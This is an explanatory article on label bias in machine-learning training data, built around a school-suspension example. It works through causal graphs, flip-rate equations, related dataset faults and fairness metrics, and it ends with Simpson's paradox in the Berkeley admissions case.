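# Label bias in training data: the causal definition, its evidence and its limits

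## What are labels, protected attributes and causal graphs?

Label bias arises when a person's race, sex or similar characteristic affects the label they receive in a machine-learning model's training data in a way the facts do not warrant. Suppose a school district wants to predict which pupils will misbehave. It has no full record of misbehaviour, so it trains a model on suspensions instead. If schools suspend Black pupils more readily than white pupils for the same conduct, the record exaggerates the misbehaviour of Black pupils relative to white pupils, and a model that fits the record well will do the same. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues, 2018) gave this example and defined label bias by the causal link between group and label.

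### How a model learns from labels

Most models that make predictions about people are built by supervised learning. *Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Cattell and Bruch, 2021), a study for the Pittsburgh public schools, describes this as learning a pattern that leads from a set of predictor variables to an outcome. The predictor variables are called features and written X. For a pupil, they might include grades, absences and a teacher's rating of how often the child disrupts lessons. The label is the outcome somebody has already assigned to each past case.

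The most common form of training starts with a rule that contains adjustable numbers. The algorithm applies the rule to past cases, compares each prediction, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), with the label, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the total disagreement. It repeats this until the disagreement stops falling. The school can then apply the rule to new pupils, for whom it has features but no label yet.

Somerville, Ünlü and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Learning Methodology to Identify Predictors of Non-Response to MTSS-B*, tried to identify early which children would continue to have behaviour problems despite a prevention programme at their school. The features included teachers' ratings of each child's disruptive behaviour, concentration and family involvement, collected at 42 elementary schools, along with race, sex and eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals. The labels came from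 Maryland's state records on the same 16,907 pupils and showed whether each had at least one in-school suspension, out-of-school suspension or arrest between grades 6 and 12. For out-of-school suspension, which 28.3% of the pupils had experienced, the best model agreed with the label 83% of the time after the team added synthetic cases to balance the two classes.

The 83% is how often the model's predictions match the suspension record. The team set out to study behaviour, but this figure can't be used to work out how often the model is right about behaviour, and the team notes that discrimination plays a part in whom schools suspend.

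### True labels, recorded labels and proxies

Y is the true label, the fact that the label should capture (here, whether the pupil misbehaved). Ỹ ("Y-tilde") is the label recorded in the dataset (whether the school suspended the pupil). *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses the same symbols and treats Ỹ as a biased and noisy stand-in for a fair label that nobody observes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead writes Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the recorded label.

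Training uses X and Ỹ. Given enough data and a flexible enough rule, the usual methods drive the model's score towards

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | X),

the probability of a suspension for a pupil with those features. Y appears nowhere in that expression. This is the sense in which a model treats the recorded label as truth: no other standard enters the calculation. Testing does not ordinarily expose the problem either, because developers hold back part of the same dataset and score the model against the same kind of label. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, single out the label for this reason. A bias in some feature may or may not distort the predictions. A bias in the target variable is certain to distort them, relative to the thing one meant to predict.

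What counts as the true label depends on what the model is for. The Pittsburgh model that Cattell and Bruch examined gives every pupil a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an out-of-school suspension in the next quarter, so that staff can direct support to those at risk. If the aim is to prevent suspensions, then suspension is the true label. Y and Ỹ are the same apart from clerical errors, so label bias cannot arise. But if someone uses the score to predict how pupils will behave, suspension becomes a doubtful label.

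A proxy label is a measurable quantity that stands in for a true label that nobody can observe, or that would cost too much to observe. Suspension, for example, is a proxy for misbehaviour. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses arrest as a proxy for offending and medical spending as a proxy for medical need, and Guerdan and colleagues add supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance. Some proxies are much closer to the truth than others. Barocas and colleagues point out that a court can directly measure whether a defendant turned up for trial, whereas "creditworthiness" is a notion that lenders created for their own purposes, not a property people have in the way they have a height. In such cases it is hard to say what the true label Y would be, even with perfect records.

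A proxy can be poor without being unfair to any group. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use "label bias" for any error in measuring the outcome, whoever it affects. Hinnefeld and colleagues use it more narrowly, for error that traces back to a protected attribute.

### Protected attributes and base rates

A protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or ethics restricts different treatment. It may be left out of the features, but this does not remove its influence, because other inputs can reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history, and Hinnefeld and colleagues note that American mortgage lenders once used zip codes as a substitute for race. Such an input is called a proxy feature, which is different from a proxy label because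 labels are on the output side of the model.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, Pr(Y = 1 | A = a). Base rates can differ for reasons other than prejudice. Hinnefeld and colleagues note that breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. A diagnostic model that flagged both sexes equally often would therefore be a bad one.

Datasets, however, contain only the recorded rate, Pr(Ỹ = 1 | A = a). The datasets that Ceccon and colleagues tabulate include Adult, a standard test set from US census records, in which 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. Income is close to a plain fact, so these figures are probably near the base rates for the people in the dataset. *Child protective services involvement and exclusionary school discipline* reports that schools had suspended 51.7% of the Black pupils and 8.5% of the white pupils in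 its sample, with a caution that suspension is itself subject to racial bias. Unlike the income figures, these are therefore not reliable estimates of base rates, in this case of misbehaviour.

Base rates and recorded rates are tied together by simple arithmetic:

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | A = a) × Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) + Pr(Y = 0 | A = a) × Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

A group's suspension rate is the share of its pupils who misbehaved and were suspended, plus the share who were suspended without misbehaving. If we assume for simplicity that schools never suspend pupils who did not misbehave, the second term is zero. Two quite different situations can then produce the same records for two groups, A = 0 and A = 1.

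| | Pupils who misbehave (A = 0, A = 1) | Misbehaving pupils whom schools suspend (A = 0, A = 1) | Recorded suspension rate (A = 0, A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal conduct | 10%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 5%, 10% |
| Unequal punishment | 20%, 20% | 25%, 50% | 5%, 10% |

A larger dataset would not help, because even with a million pupils the rates would still be 5% and 10% in both worlds. To tell the two worlds apart, we need either independent information about Y or an assumption about how the records were created.

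### Causal graphs

A causal graph records such assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues explain that each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to the variable it affects. The arrow Y → Ỹ means that misbehaviour affects suspension, so if the pupil had behaved differently and nothing else had changed, the chance of a suspension would have been different. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often the stronger one, because it rules out any direct effect.

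A graph for the school example can make do with four variables. Let N be the neighbourhood a pupil lives in, and suppose that race affects where families live, through discrimination in housing for instance, and that conditions in the neighbourhood affect conduct. The arrows are then:

A → Ỹ

A → N → Y → Ỹ

A path is a chain of connected arrows, and in this graph two paths lead from race to suspension. The single arrow from A to Ỹ represents schools that treat the same conduct differently depending on race. The path through N and Y represents a real difference in conduct, which schools then record. The correlation between A and Ỹ, the raw difference between 5% and 10%, combines the effects of both paths.

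To isolate the direct arrow, one has to change A while holding Y fixed. In practice that means comparing pupils who behaved alike:

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) − Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

In the unequal-conduct case, the difference is 50% − 50%, or zero. In the unequal-punishment case, it is 50% − 25%, or 25 percentage points. The effect therefore differs between the two cases, even though the correlation is the same. The school can't do this calculation because it requires Y, which the school doesn't have.

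Comparing like with like can still mislead if the graph omits a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables. A confounder makes the variables move together even when neither affects the other. For example, trouble at home might make a child both miss school and behave disruptively. Absences would then predict disruption quite well, so a model could use them, but bringing the child to school every morning might not change the disruption. Comparing children with similar troubles at home holds the confounder fixed and removes the false appearance of an effect. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured.

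Neighbourhood could play this part in the school graph. If schools in poorer areas also have stricter rules, the graph gains an arrow N → Ỹ, which makes N a common cause of conduct and suspension. Comparing pupils who behaved alike then leaves open a second route from race to suspension, through the strictness of the local school. To isolate the direct arrow, an analyst must hold N fixed as well. Whether the analyst should isolate it depends on which routes are unwarranted, which can't be decided by calculation.

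Holding a variable fixed can also create a correlation. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use a graph in which a person's behaviour and the level of policing in their neighbourhood both affect arrests. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, then of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. Among people with equal records, policing and offending are therefore negatively correlated, although they are nearly unrelated in the whole population. Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it a collider. Ỹ is a collider in the school graph, with arrows from A and Y, so a study of only suspended pupils can give misleading results. If schools punish one group more readily, its suspended members will on average have misbehaved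 less than other suspended pupils.

Analysts draw these graphs from knowledge of how the records were produced, and a wrong graph gives a wrong estimate of the effect. Guerdan and colleagues built theirs from documented cases, then looked for counterexamples with researchers from other disciplines. Graphs usually get no more checking than this before analysts use them. Researchers also dispute whether an arrow can start at A, because that would treat race or sex as a cause.

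### Label noise and two namesakes

Label noise is the general term for recorded labels that differ from the true ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) classifies it by what the errors depend on. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the true label, as when annotators mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the individual case, so the errors follow Pr(Ỹ | X, Y). *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

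Labels are biased when the chance of an error, given the true label, depends on the protected attribute. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise uses the term only for labels that are systematically wrong in ways that differ across groups. With a yes-or-no label and two groups, four flip rates describe the errors completely. These are the probabilities, in each group, that a true 1 becomes a 0 and that a true 0 becomes a 1. *ProbLog4Fairness* models label bias this way. In the world of unequal punishment above, the flip rate from misbehaviour to good behaviour is 75% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, and the flip rate in the other direction is zero in both.

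Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, giving a model more information about the proxy will in general also improve its predictions of the true outcome. This is not guaranteed when the error is systematic.

In real data, label noise and label bias are harder to separate. Suppose the clinics that serve one ethnic group have older X-ray machines. That group will have more blurry images and therefore more wrong labels, although no radiologist ever looks at a patient's ethnicity. On a graph, this is a path from A through image quality to Ỹ. Researchers who study noise would call these errors instance-dependent, and those who study fairness might well call them label bias.

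"Label bias" also names two problems unrelated to protected attributes. In models that tag sequences, such as the words of a sentence, it means a tendency to favour states with few outgoing transitions. *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) recounts that Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira designed a new kind of model in 2001 to avoid this. In work on prompting language models, it means a tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question. For example, *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" for every model in its yes-no tests.

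## What does the causal definition of label bias say?

Hinnefeld and colleagues say a dataset has label bias when there is a causal link between a protected attribute and the label an individual receives, and that link is "not warranted by ground truth". Ground truth is the true label, Y. They present their classification of dataset biases as consistent with earlier ones, and add an emphasis on how a bias came about.

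For suspensions to show label bias, a pupil's race has to affect the label. A difference between two suspension rates is not enough, because it can have many causes. Random errors do not count either, however common they are, because the causal link must start at a protected attribute. The link must also end at the label, so the fault lies in the record and not in the model. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for medical scans in *No Fair Lunch*. Dataset bias would show up even in a model that made no errors on its training data, whereas algorithmic bias comes from the model's own imperfections. The condition about ground truth allows for real differences between groups. In the breast cancer example, sex affects the diagnosis only through the disease, so its effect is not label bias.

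### Paths through the true label and around it

The 2018 paper has no graph for its definition, but the school graph already contains both kinds of path it needs:

A → Y → Ỹ (no label bias)

A → Ỹ (label bias)

Either arrow from A can stand for a longer chain, such as one that includes the neighbourhood. The definition distinguishes these chains only by whether they pass through Y.

Jones and colleagues arrive at much the same graph. They call it a prevalence disparity when a path leads from the protected attribute to the disease itself, and an annotation disparity when a path leads from the attribute to the criteria used to label patients. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) illustrates both with chest X-rays. The disease may be more common among the men in a dataset than among the women, or hospitals with different diagnostic practices may label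 the two sexes differently.

An annotation disparity can arise without anyone being prejudiced. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a dataset in which a language model extracts the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. If the model is less accurate on reports in one language, patients whose reports are in that language get less accurate labels. The causal path runs from the patient's group to the language of the report to the label, without passing through the disease.

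Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, give a more general rule. They call a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Any other variable shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path reaches it from A without passing through a resolving variable. Label bias is the special case in which the variable is Ỹ and only Y is resolving. On this strict reading of the 2018 definition, the path from race through the strictness of the local school counts as label bias because it bypasses conduct. Someone who thinks each school may set its own rules would treat strictness as resolving too, but they would be disagreeing about what "unwarranted" means, not about the graph.

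### Holding the true label fixed

The graph translates into a formula with the help of the controlled direct effect, which Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines as the change in an outcome when one changes a cause and holds the intermediate variables at a set value. Let do(A = 1) mean that A takes the value 1 by intervention, as opposed to our merely observing that it is 1. For each value y of the true label, define

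D(y) = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(Y = y)) − Pr(Ỹ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(Y = y)).

Label bias exists if D(1) or D(0) differs from zero. In the school example, D(1) concerns pupils who misbehaved and D(0) pupils who did not. The two can differ because a school might treat both groups equally when punishing real offences, yet blame one group more often for things it did not do. Pearl's strictest version holds every other cause of the outcome fixed, which leaves only the arrow from A. D(y) holds only Y fixed, so it combines the effects of all routes that bypass Y, including the one through strict local schools.

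Pearl's example is a hiring discrimination lawsuit. The employer has to show that race or sex does not directly influence who gets the job, even if it has an influence through qualifications. He quotes a 1996 American ruling in which the central question is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. To capture this, Pearl leaves each person's qualifications as they are instead of setting them all to one value, and calls the resulting effect the natural direct effect. For suspensions, this effect is the change in group 0's suspension rate if schools treated its pupils as they treat group 1 but the pupils behaved as they do now. If nothing else affects both conduct and suspension, it equals the average of D(1) and D(0), weighted by the shares of group 0 that do and do not misbehave.

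Both quantities are averages and can hide bias in individual cases. If half the teachers are harsher on Black pupils and the other half are harsher on white pupils by the same amount, D(1) can be zero even though every pupil's race affects the outcome.

### When the data and the causes disagree

Nobody can reassign a pupil's race, so in practice analysts fall back on comparing pupils who behaved alike. They check whether Ỹ depends on A given Y, that is, whether

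Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) ≠ Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0)

for some y. The difference between these two probabilities equals D(y) if no third variable affects the recorded label together with either the attribute or the true label. Otherwise the two can come apart in both directions.

Suppose half the pupils in each group have trouble at home, and this makes them more likely to misbehave. In group 0, 20% of these pupils misbehave and none of the others do. Conditions in group 1's neighbourhoods add 20 points to both figures, which makes them 40% and 20%. Schools make allowances for trouble at home, and suspend 30% of misbehaving pupils who have it and 60% of those who don't, whatever their race. All the misbehaving pupils in group 0 have trouble at home, so schools suspend 30% of them. In group 1, only two-thirds do, so schools suspend

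2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 60% = 40%.

In the data, suspension rates differ by ten points between the two groups among pupils who behaved alike, even though race affects the record only through conduct. If every pupil in both groups misbehaved, schools would suspend 45% of each group, so D(1) is zero.

If the same schools now favour group 1 by ten percentage points, suspending 20% and 50% of its misbehaving pupils instead of 30% and 60%, the suspension rate among misbehaving pupils is 30% in both groups. Suspension no longer depends on race in the data, although schools now treat pupils differently because of race.

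*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes how Zhang and Bareinboim split the difference in a model's error rates between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains the spurious part as the difference that would remain between two groups with the same true outcome if both had the same value of the protected attribute. The same split works for labels, with Ỹ in place of the prediction. In the first version of the example, the ten points are entirely spurious.

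Kilbertus and colleagues point out that independence given Y does not capture the idea that A should act only through the true label. They prove, for optimal predictors, that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the observed variables can determine in general whether there is unresolved discrimination. The proof relies on cases that violate faithfulness, the assumption that the graph implies every independence in the data. This assumption fails, for instance, when two paths happen to cancel. If two paths around Y cancel exactly, even D(y) is zero, and the bias is visible only in the graph. An exact accidental cancellation seems unlikely in school records, where unmeasured variables such as trouble at home are the more practical worry.

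### The flip-rate equation

Flip rates give a shorter form of the equation that ties a group's recorded rate to its base rate. For group a, let f be the share of true positives that flip to negative and g the share of true negatives that flip to positive. Then

recorded rate = (1 − f) × base rate + g × (1 − base rate).

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom misbehave. Schools suspend 60% of the misbehaving pupils in group 1 and 40% in group 0, and nobody else. So f is 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 0, and g is zero in both.

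Group 1: 0.6 × 20% + 0 × 80% = 12%

Group 0: 0.4 × 20% + 0 × 80% = 8%

Group 1 has 50% more suspensions than group 0 for identical conduct. If the groups differ in nothing else that affects suspension, D(1) is 20 points and D(0) is zero. The natural direct effect is 20% of 20 points, or four points, which is the whole difference between the recorded rates.

Both recorded rates are below the true 20%, and group 1 has more accurate labels, with 80 wrong against 120 in group 0. Counting errors therefore doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. Group 1 is worse off because schools overlook more of group 0's misbehaviour.

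The same records could also come from false accusations. Suppose schools suspend 40% of misbehaving pupils in both groups, but also 5% of the well-behaved pupils in group 1. Group 1's recorded rate is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, which is again 12%. Group 1 has four times as many well-behaved pupils as misbehaving ones, so a small flip rate among the well-behaved has a large effect.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, apply the equation to individuals as well as to groups. They imagine a fair world that we see only through a distorted dataset, and represent label bias by a hidden switch that reverses the true label when it is on. For people with features x in group a, the same arithmetic gives

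Pr(Ỹ = 1 | x, a) = (1 − f) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, a) + g × Pr(Y = 0 | x, a).

Since Pr(Y = 0 | x, a) is 1 − Pr(Y = 1 | x, a), this becomes

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | x, a) = g + (1 − f − g) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, a).

Within each group, the recorded probability is a straight-line function of the true one. The line runs from g for people certain to be true negatives to 1 − f for those certain to be true positives. With the flip rates of 40% and 60% above, a pupil with an even chance of misbehaving has a 30% chance of suspension in group 1 and 20% in group 0. As long as f and g add up to less than one, the line slopes upwards and the order of pupils within a group stays the same. Only comparisons between the groups go wrong, so corrections based on flip rates can work by adjusting each group's scores differently.

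### What the straight line assumes

The line depends on the assumption that, given Y and A, the chance of a flip does not vary with the features. Favier and colleagues call this their "banality of evil" principle and concede that it may not fit the real world perfectly. The equation for whole groups holds without this assumption, whatever causes the flips, because f and g are averages there.

Average suspension rates can also differ between groups without unequal treatment. Suppose schools suspend 90% of pupils who fight and 30% of those who are insolent, regardless of race. If fighting makes up half the misbehaviour in group 1 and a sixth of it in group 0, schools suspend 60% of misbehaving pupils in group 1 and 40% in group 0. These rates match those in the example of equal conduct, but here schools treat each offence the same way in both groups. The apparent bias arises because "misbehaved"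 is too coarse a true label. If Y records the kind of offence, the effect of race runs through Y and the apparent bias disappears. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to say how finely Y divides up conduct, because that choice can determine whether there is label bias.

Even the bias that Hinnefeld and colleagues added to their own test data breaks the assumption. They converted scores between 0 and 1 into labels, using a cut-off for a positive label of 0.3 for white people and 0.7 for Black people instead of the unbiased 0.5. A Black person with a score of 0.6 therefore loses a positive label, while one with 0.9 keeps it. The bias changes labels only in the middle of the range, so the relation between true and recorded labels is not a straight line.

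Other papers describe the distortion with different formulas. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) keeps only one of the four flip rates. Some true positives in the disadvantaged group become negatives, and all other labels are correct. Ceccon and colleagues inject bias into their datasets in the same way. In both papers the positive label stands for something desirable, such as a loan, so people are harmed by wrong negative labels. Because a suspension is undesirable, the harm there comes from wrong positive labels.

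*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) models a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased. It assumes that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. If bias means unequal rates of positive labels, it follows that the labeller multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group. Halving the odds turns a true probability of 50% into 33% and 90% into 82%, and leaves 100% unchanged. Flipping 40% of positive labels to negative would instead give 30%, 54% and 60%. The odds formula seems more natural for a labeller who hesitates over borderline cases, and the flip formula for a process that loses some records regardless of their content.

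Labels can also be numerical. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took admissions scores for 1,112 applicants to a master's programme, on a scale from 4 to 20, and treated them as the truth. They then added a random bonus averaging b points to the men's scores and subtracted a random penalty of the same average size from the women's, with b between 0 and 2.5. At the largest setting, the scores of a man and a woman of equal merit differ by five points on average. Changing A while holding Y fixed still changes Ỹ, so the causal definition still applies, but a flip rate can't measure the bias in numerical labels.

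### Equal error, sample bias and mismeasured features

Several other faults in a dataset resemble label bias. In each row of this table, 20% of the pupils in both groups really misbehave.

| Fault | What happens | Recorded rate (A = 0, A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Schools suspend 40% of misbehaving pupils in group 0 and 60% in group 1 | 8%, 12% |
| Equal error | Schools suspend 50% of misbehaving pupils in both groups | 10%, 10% |
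| Sample bias | The dataset lacks half of group 0's misbehaving pupils, but all labels are right | 11.1%, 20% |
| Mismeasured feature | Teachers' ratings overstate disruption in group 1, but all labels are right | 20%, 20% |

Equal error can't create a difference between groups. If f and g are the same in both groups, the flip-rate equation gives a recorded difference of (1 − f − g) times the true one, so equal error usually shrinks real differences. A record that misses half of all misbehaviour in both groups has no label bias under the 2018 definition, but it does in the broader sense that Isley and colleagues use. Equal error and label bias can also occur together. *ProbLog4Fairness* models a loan dataset in which a creditworthy applicant from a poor neighbourhood has a 21% chance of being refused the loan because of bias, and every applicant has a separate chance of a random mistake.

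Hinnefeld and colleagues define sample bias as occurring when the chance of entering the dataset depends on both group and label. Blum and Stangl model it by discarding some true positives from one group, whereas label bias would relabel them as negative. Favier and colleagues show that sample bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group. In the table, the odds in group 0 fall from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a positive rate of 11.1%. Jiang and Nachum's account of label bias leads to the same formula, so the formula alone can't distinguish sample bias from label bias in a dataset.

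Sometimes label bias and sample bias differ only in how the dataset treats people nobody reported. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration's model for choosing whom to audit rated foreign nationals as higher risks, and thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily. Favier and colleagues treat this as a possible case of selection bias, another name for sample bias, because Dutch fraudsters may have been missing from the data. If the data had included those fraudsters as honest claimants, it would have been label bias. Similarly, an unreported offender appears as well behaved in a dataset of all enrolled pupils but is missing from a dataset of pupils whom teachers sent to the office.

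Sample bias can look like unequal treatment. Jones and colleagues point out that selection can create the same link between group and labelling as a direct cause. Suppose the schools suspend half of the misbehaving pupils in each group, 100 out of 200. If the dataset then loses half of group 1's unsuspended misbehaving pupils, 100 of the remaining 150 (67%) have a suspension, compared with 50% in group 0. Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish measurement error from selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whether a label exists. For example, courts can observe whether a defendant commits another offence on bail only if they granted bail.

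A mismeasured feature is a fault in the inputs. *ProbLog4Fairness* gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. Medical images can differ between groups without any mismeasurement. Jones and colleagues describe places with different referral policies, where patients have ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease and the same condition therefore looks different in each place. They call this a presentation disparity, and it can occur even when all the diagnoses are correct.

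The same unequal treatment can distort both inputs and labels. Suppose a model uses last year's suspensions to predict next year's, and schools punish one group more readily in both years. The earlier suspensions are then a mismeasured feature, and the later ones are biased labels. Even with perfect labels for next year, the model's data about last year would still be distorted.

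## How does it differ from judging bias by outcomes?

Applying the causal definition requires knowing how the labels came about. Most measures that developers and regulators use require only a model's results, such as how often its predictions for each group are positive or how often they are wrong.

### Fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups. The simplest is demographic parity, or statistical parity, which Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, defines as equal rates of positive predictions in different groups. A model departs from it by

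Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

The disparate impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides one by the other. If a model predicts suspension for 12% of group 1 and 8% of group 0, the difference is four points and the ratio is 1.5, or 0.67 with the smaller rate on top. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The rule compares rates of the favourable outcome, which here is no suspension, predicted for 88% of group 1 and 92% of group 0. That ratio is 0.96, so the model passes, though the same predictions would fail if the rule were applied to the suspension rates.

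Error-rate metrics also use the true label. Equal opportunity compares the true positive rate across groups, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), which here is the share of misbehaving pupils whom the model flags. Equal mis-opportunity compares the false positive rate, the share of well-behaved pupils whom it flags. A model satisfies equalized odds if neither rate differs between groups. Predictive parity instead compares Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), the share of flagged pupils who really misbehave. Calibration makes a similar comparison at each value of a risk score.

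These formulas require Y, but developers usually have only Ỹ, and biased test labels can make the results misleading. Ceccon and colleagues consider demographic parity especially relevant where reliable labels are hard to get and a positive outcome is desirable, as in employment and credit. They recommend equal opportunity for fields such as healthcare, where labels are reasonably accurate and a missed diagnosis is particularly harmful.

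### Kinds of harm and sources of bias

Other researchers classify bias by what it does to people. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) adopts a distinction from earlier work between allocative harm, where a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm, where it stigmatizes or stereotypes a group. Turning someone down for a loan is an allocative harm. A language model that repeats stereotypes does representational harm even if nobody loses a loan or a job because of it. Classifying a harm this way does not identify its cause. An unjustified loan refusal could result from biased labels or from too little data on the applicant's group.

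Taxonomies that classify bias by its source or stage are much closer to the causal definition than judging bias by outcomes is. Suresh and Guttag's framework has seven sources of harm, and they use two models to show why the source matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, trained on scores that people gave to earlier applicants. It rarely rates women as suitable, so he also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. The first model's training data had included too few women. The second model was trained on biased human scores, and the new data contained more of them.

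In their framework, the co-worker's problem is measurement bias, which covers faults in choosing, collecting or computing features and labels. They describe three ways it can arise. The method of measurement may differ between groups, as when a company monitors one factory more strictly than another and so records more mistakes there. Its accuracy may differ, as when doctors misdiagnose some groups more often. The proxy may also be too simple, as when a grade average stands for everything that makes a student successful. Label bias overlaps with all three but is narrower, because measurement bias includes mismeasured features and does not have to start at a protected attribute.

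Historical bias, another of the seven sources, can arise even when data are perfectly measured and sampled, if the world they describe leads to a harmful model. In that case, all the labels are correct, so there is no label bias.

Other taxonomies classify bias differently. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), by Mehrabi and colleagues, places types of bias on the arrows of a loop between data, algorithm and user, because a model's decisions affect the data that later models learn from. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorts bias into user, data and model bias, where user bias comes from human decisions during design and development. It found 34 papers that discuss data bias and only 13 that discuss user bias. The school example fits both user and data bias, because a developer chose suspension as the label and schools produced the suspensions.

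Hinnefeld and colleagues do not present their scheme as a rival to such taxonomies, and cite a 2013 chapter by Toon Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė as an earlier taxonomy that their scheme agrees with. Their emphasis on causal origin makes a modest difference. Suresh and Guttag's factory example already describes a causal path to the recorded label that bypasses the workers' actual mistakes, but the 2018 definition adds a test that one can apply to a particular label.

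### The same gap from different causes

The causal definition differs much more from demographic parity. In the table below, case 1 is the earlier example in which both groups behave alike but schools punish them differently. As before, schools suspend no well-behaved pupils, and nothing else affects suspension.

| Case | Pupils who misbehave (A = 0, A = 1) | Misbehaving pupils whom schools suspend (A = 0, A = 1) | Recorded rate (A = 0, A = 1) | Label bias |
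|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unequal punishment | 20%, 20% | 40%, 60% | 8%, 12% | Yes |
| 2. Unequal conduct | 20%, 30% | 40%, 40% | 8%, 12% | No |
| 3. Both, in opposite directions | 30%, 20% | 40%, 60% | 12%, 12% | Yes |

In case 2, race affects the record only through conduct, but the four-point gap and the ratio of 1.5 are the same as in case 1.

The district in case 2 could remove the gap by lowering group 1's suspension rate to 8%. Schools would then suspend 8/30, or about 27%, of the misbehaving pupils in group 1, and still 40% of those in group 0. The records would satisfy demographic parity but would now have label bias against group 0.

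In Case 3, the two groups have the same suspension rate, yet a misbehaving pupil in group 1 is one and a half times as likely to be suspended as one in group 0. If schools treated group 1 as they treat group 0, group 1's rate would fall to 8%, four points below group 0's. Real differences in conduct and treatment are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they can partly cancel, so a small gap in recorded rates is weak evidence that treatment differs only a little.

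Error-rate metrics do better here if someone knows the true labels. An analyst can treat the school as the predictor and each suspension as its prediction that the pupil misbehaved. The gap in true positive rates is then the same comparison of pupils who behaved alike that analysts use to estimate D(1). This gap is 20 points in cases 1 and 3 and zero in case 2. Equalized odds therefore comes close to the causal definition when it is applied to the record instead of the model and uses true labels. The two can still give different results when a third variable, such as trouble at home, affects both conduct and punishment.

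Some error-based metrics work differently. All three cases satisfy predictive parity, because every suspended pupil in both groups misbehaved. A school could justify each suspension by the pupil's behaviour and still punish one group more readily.

### A gap that reverses

The size and even the direction of a gap can depend on how one groups the data. Hinnefeld and colleagues use the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. The figures for the whole university showed a bias against women, but the figures by department showed a bias in their favour, because women had applied more often to departments that accepted a smaller share of their applicants.

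Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. The first admits 60% of men and 65% of women, and the second admits 20% of men and 25% of women. If 80 of the men and 20 of the women apply to the first department, then

men: 80 × 60% + 20 × 20% = 48 + 4 = 52 admitted

women: 20 × 65% + 80 × 25% = 13 + 20 = 33 admitted.

In each department, women's admission rate is five points higher than men's, but across the whole university, men's rate is 19 points higher than women's. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

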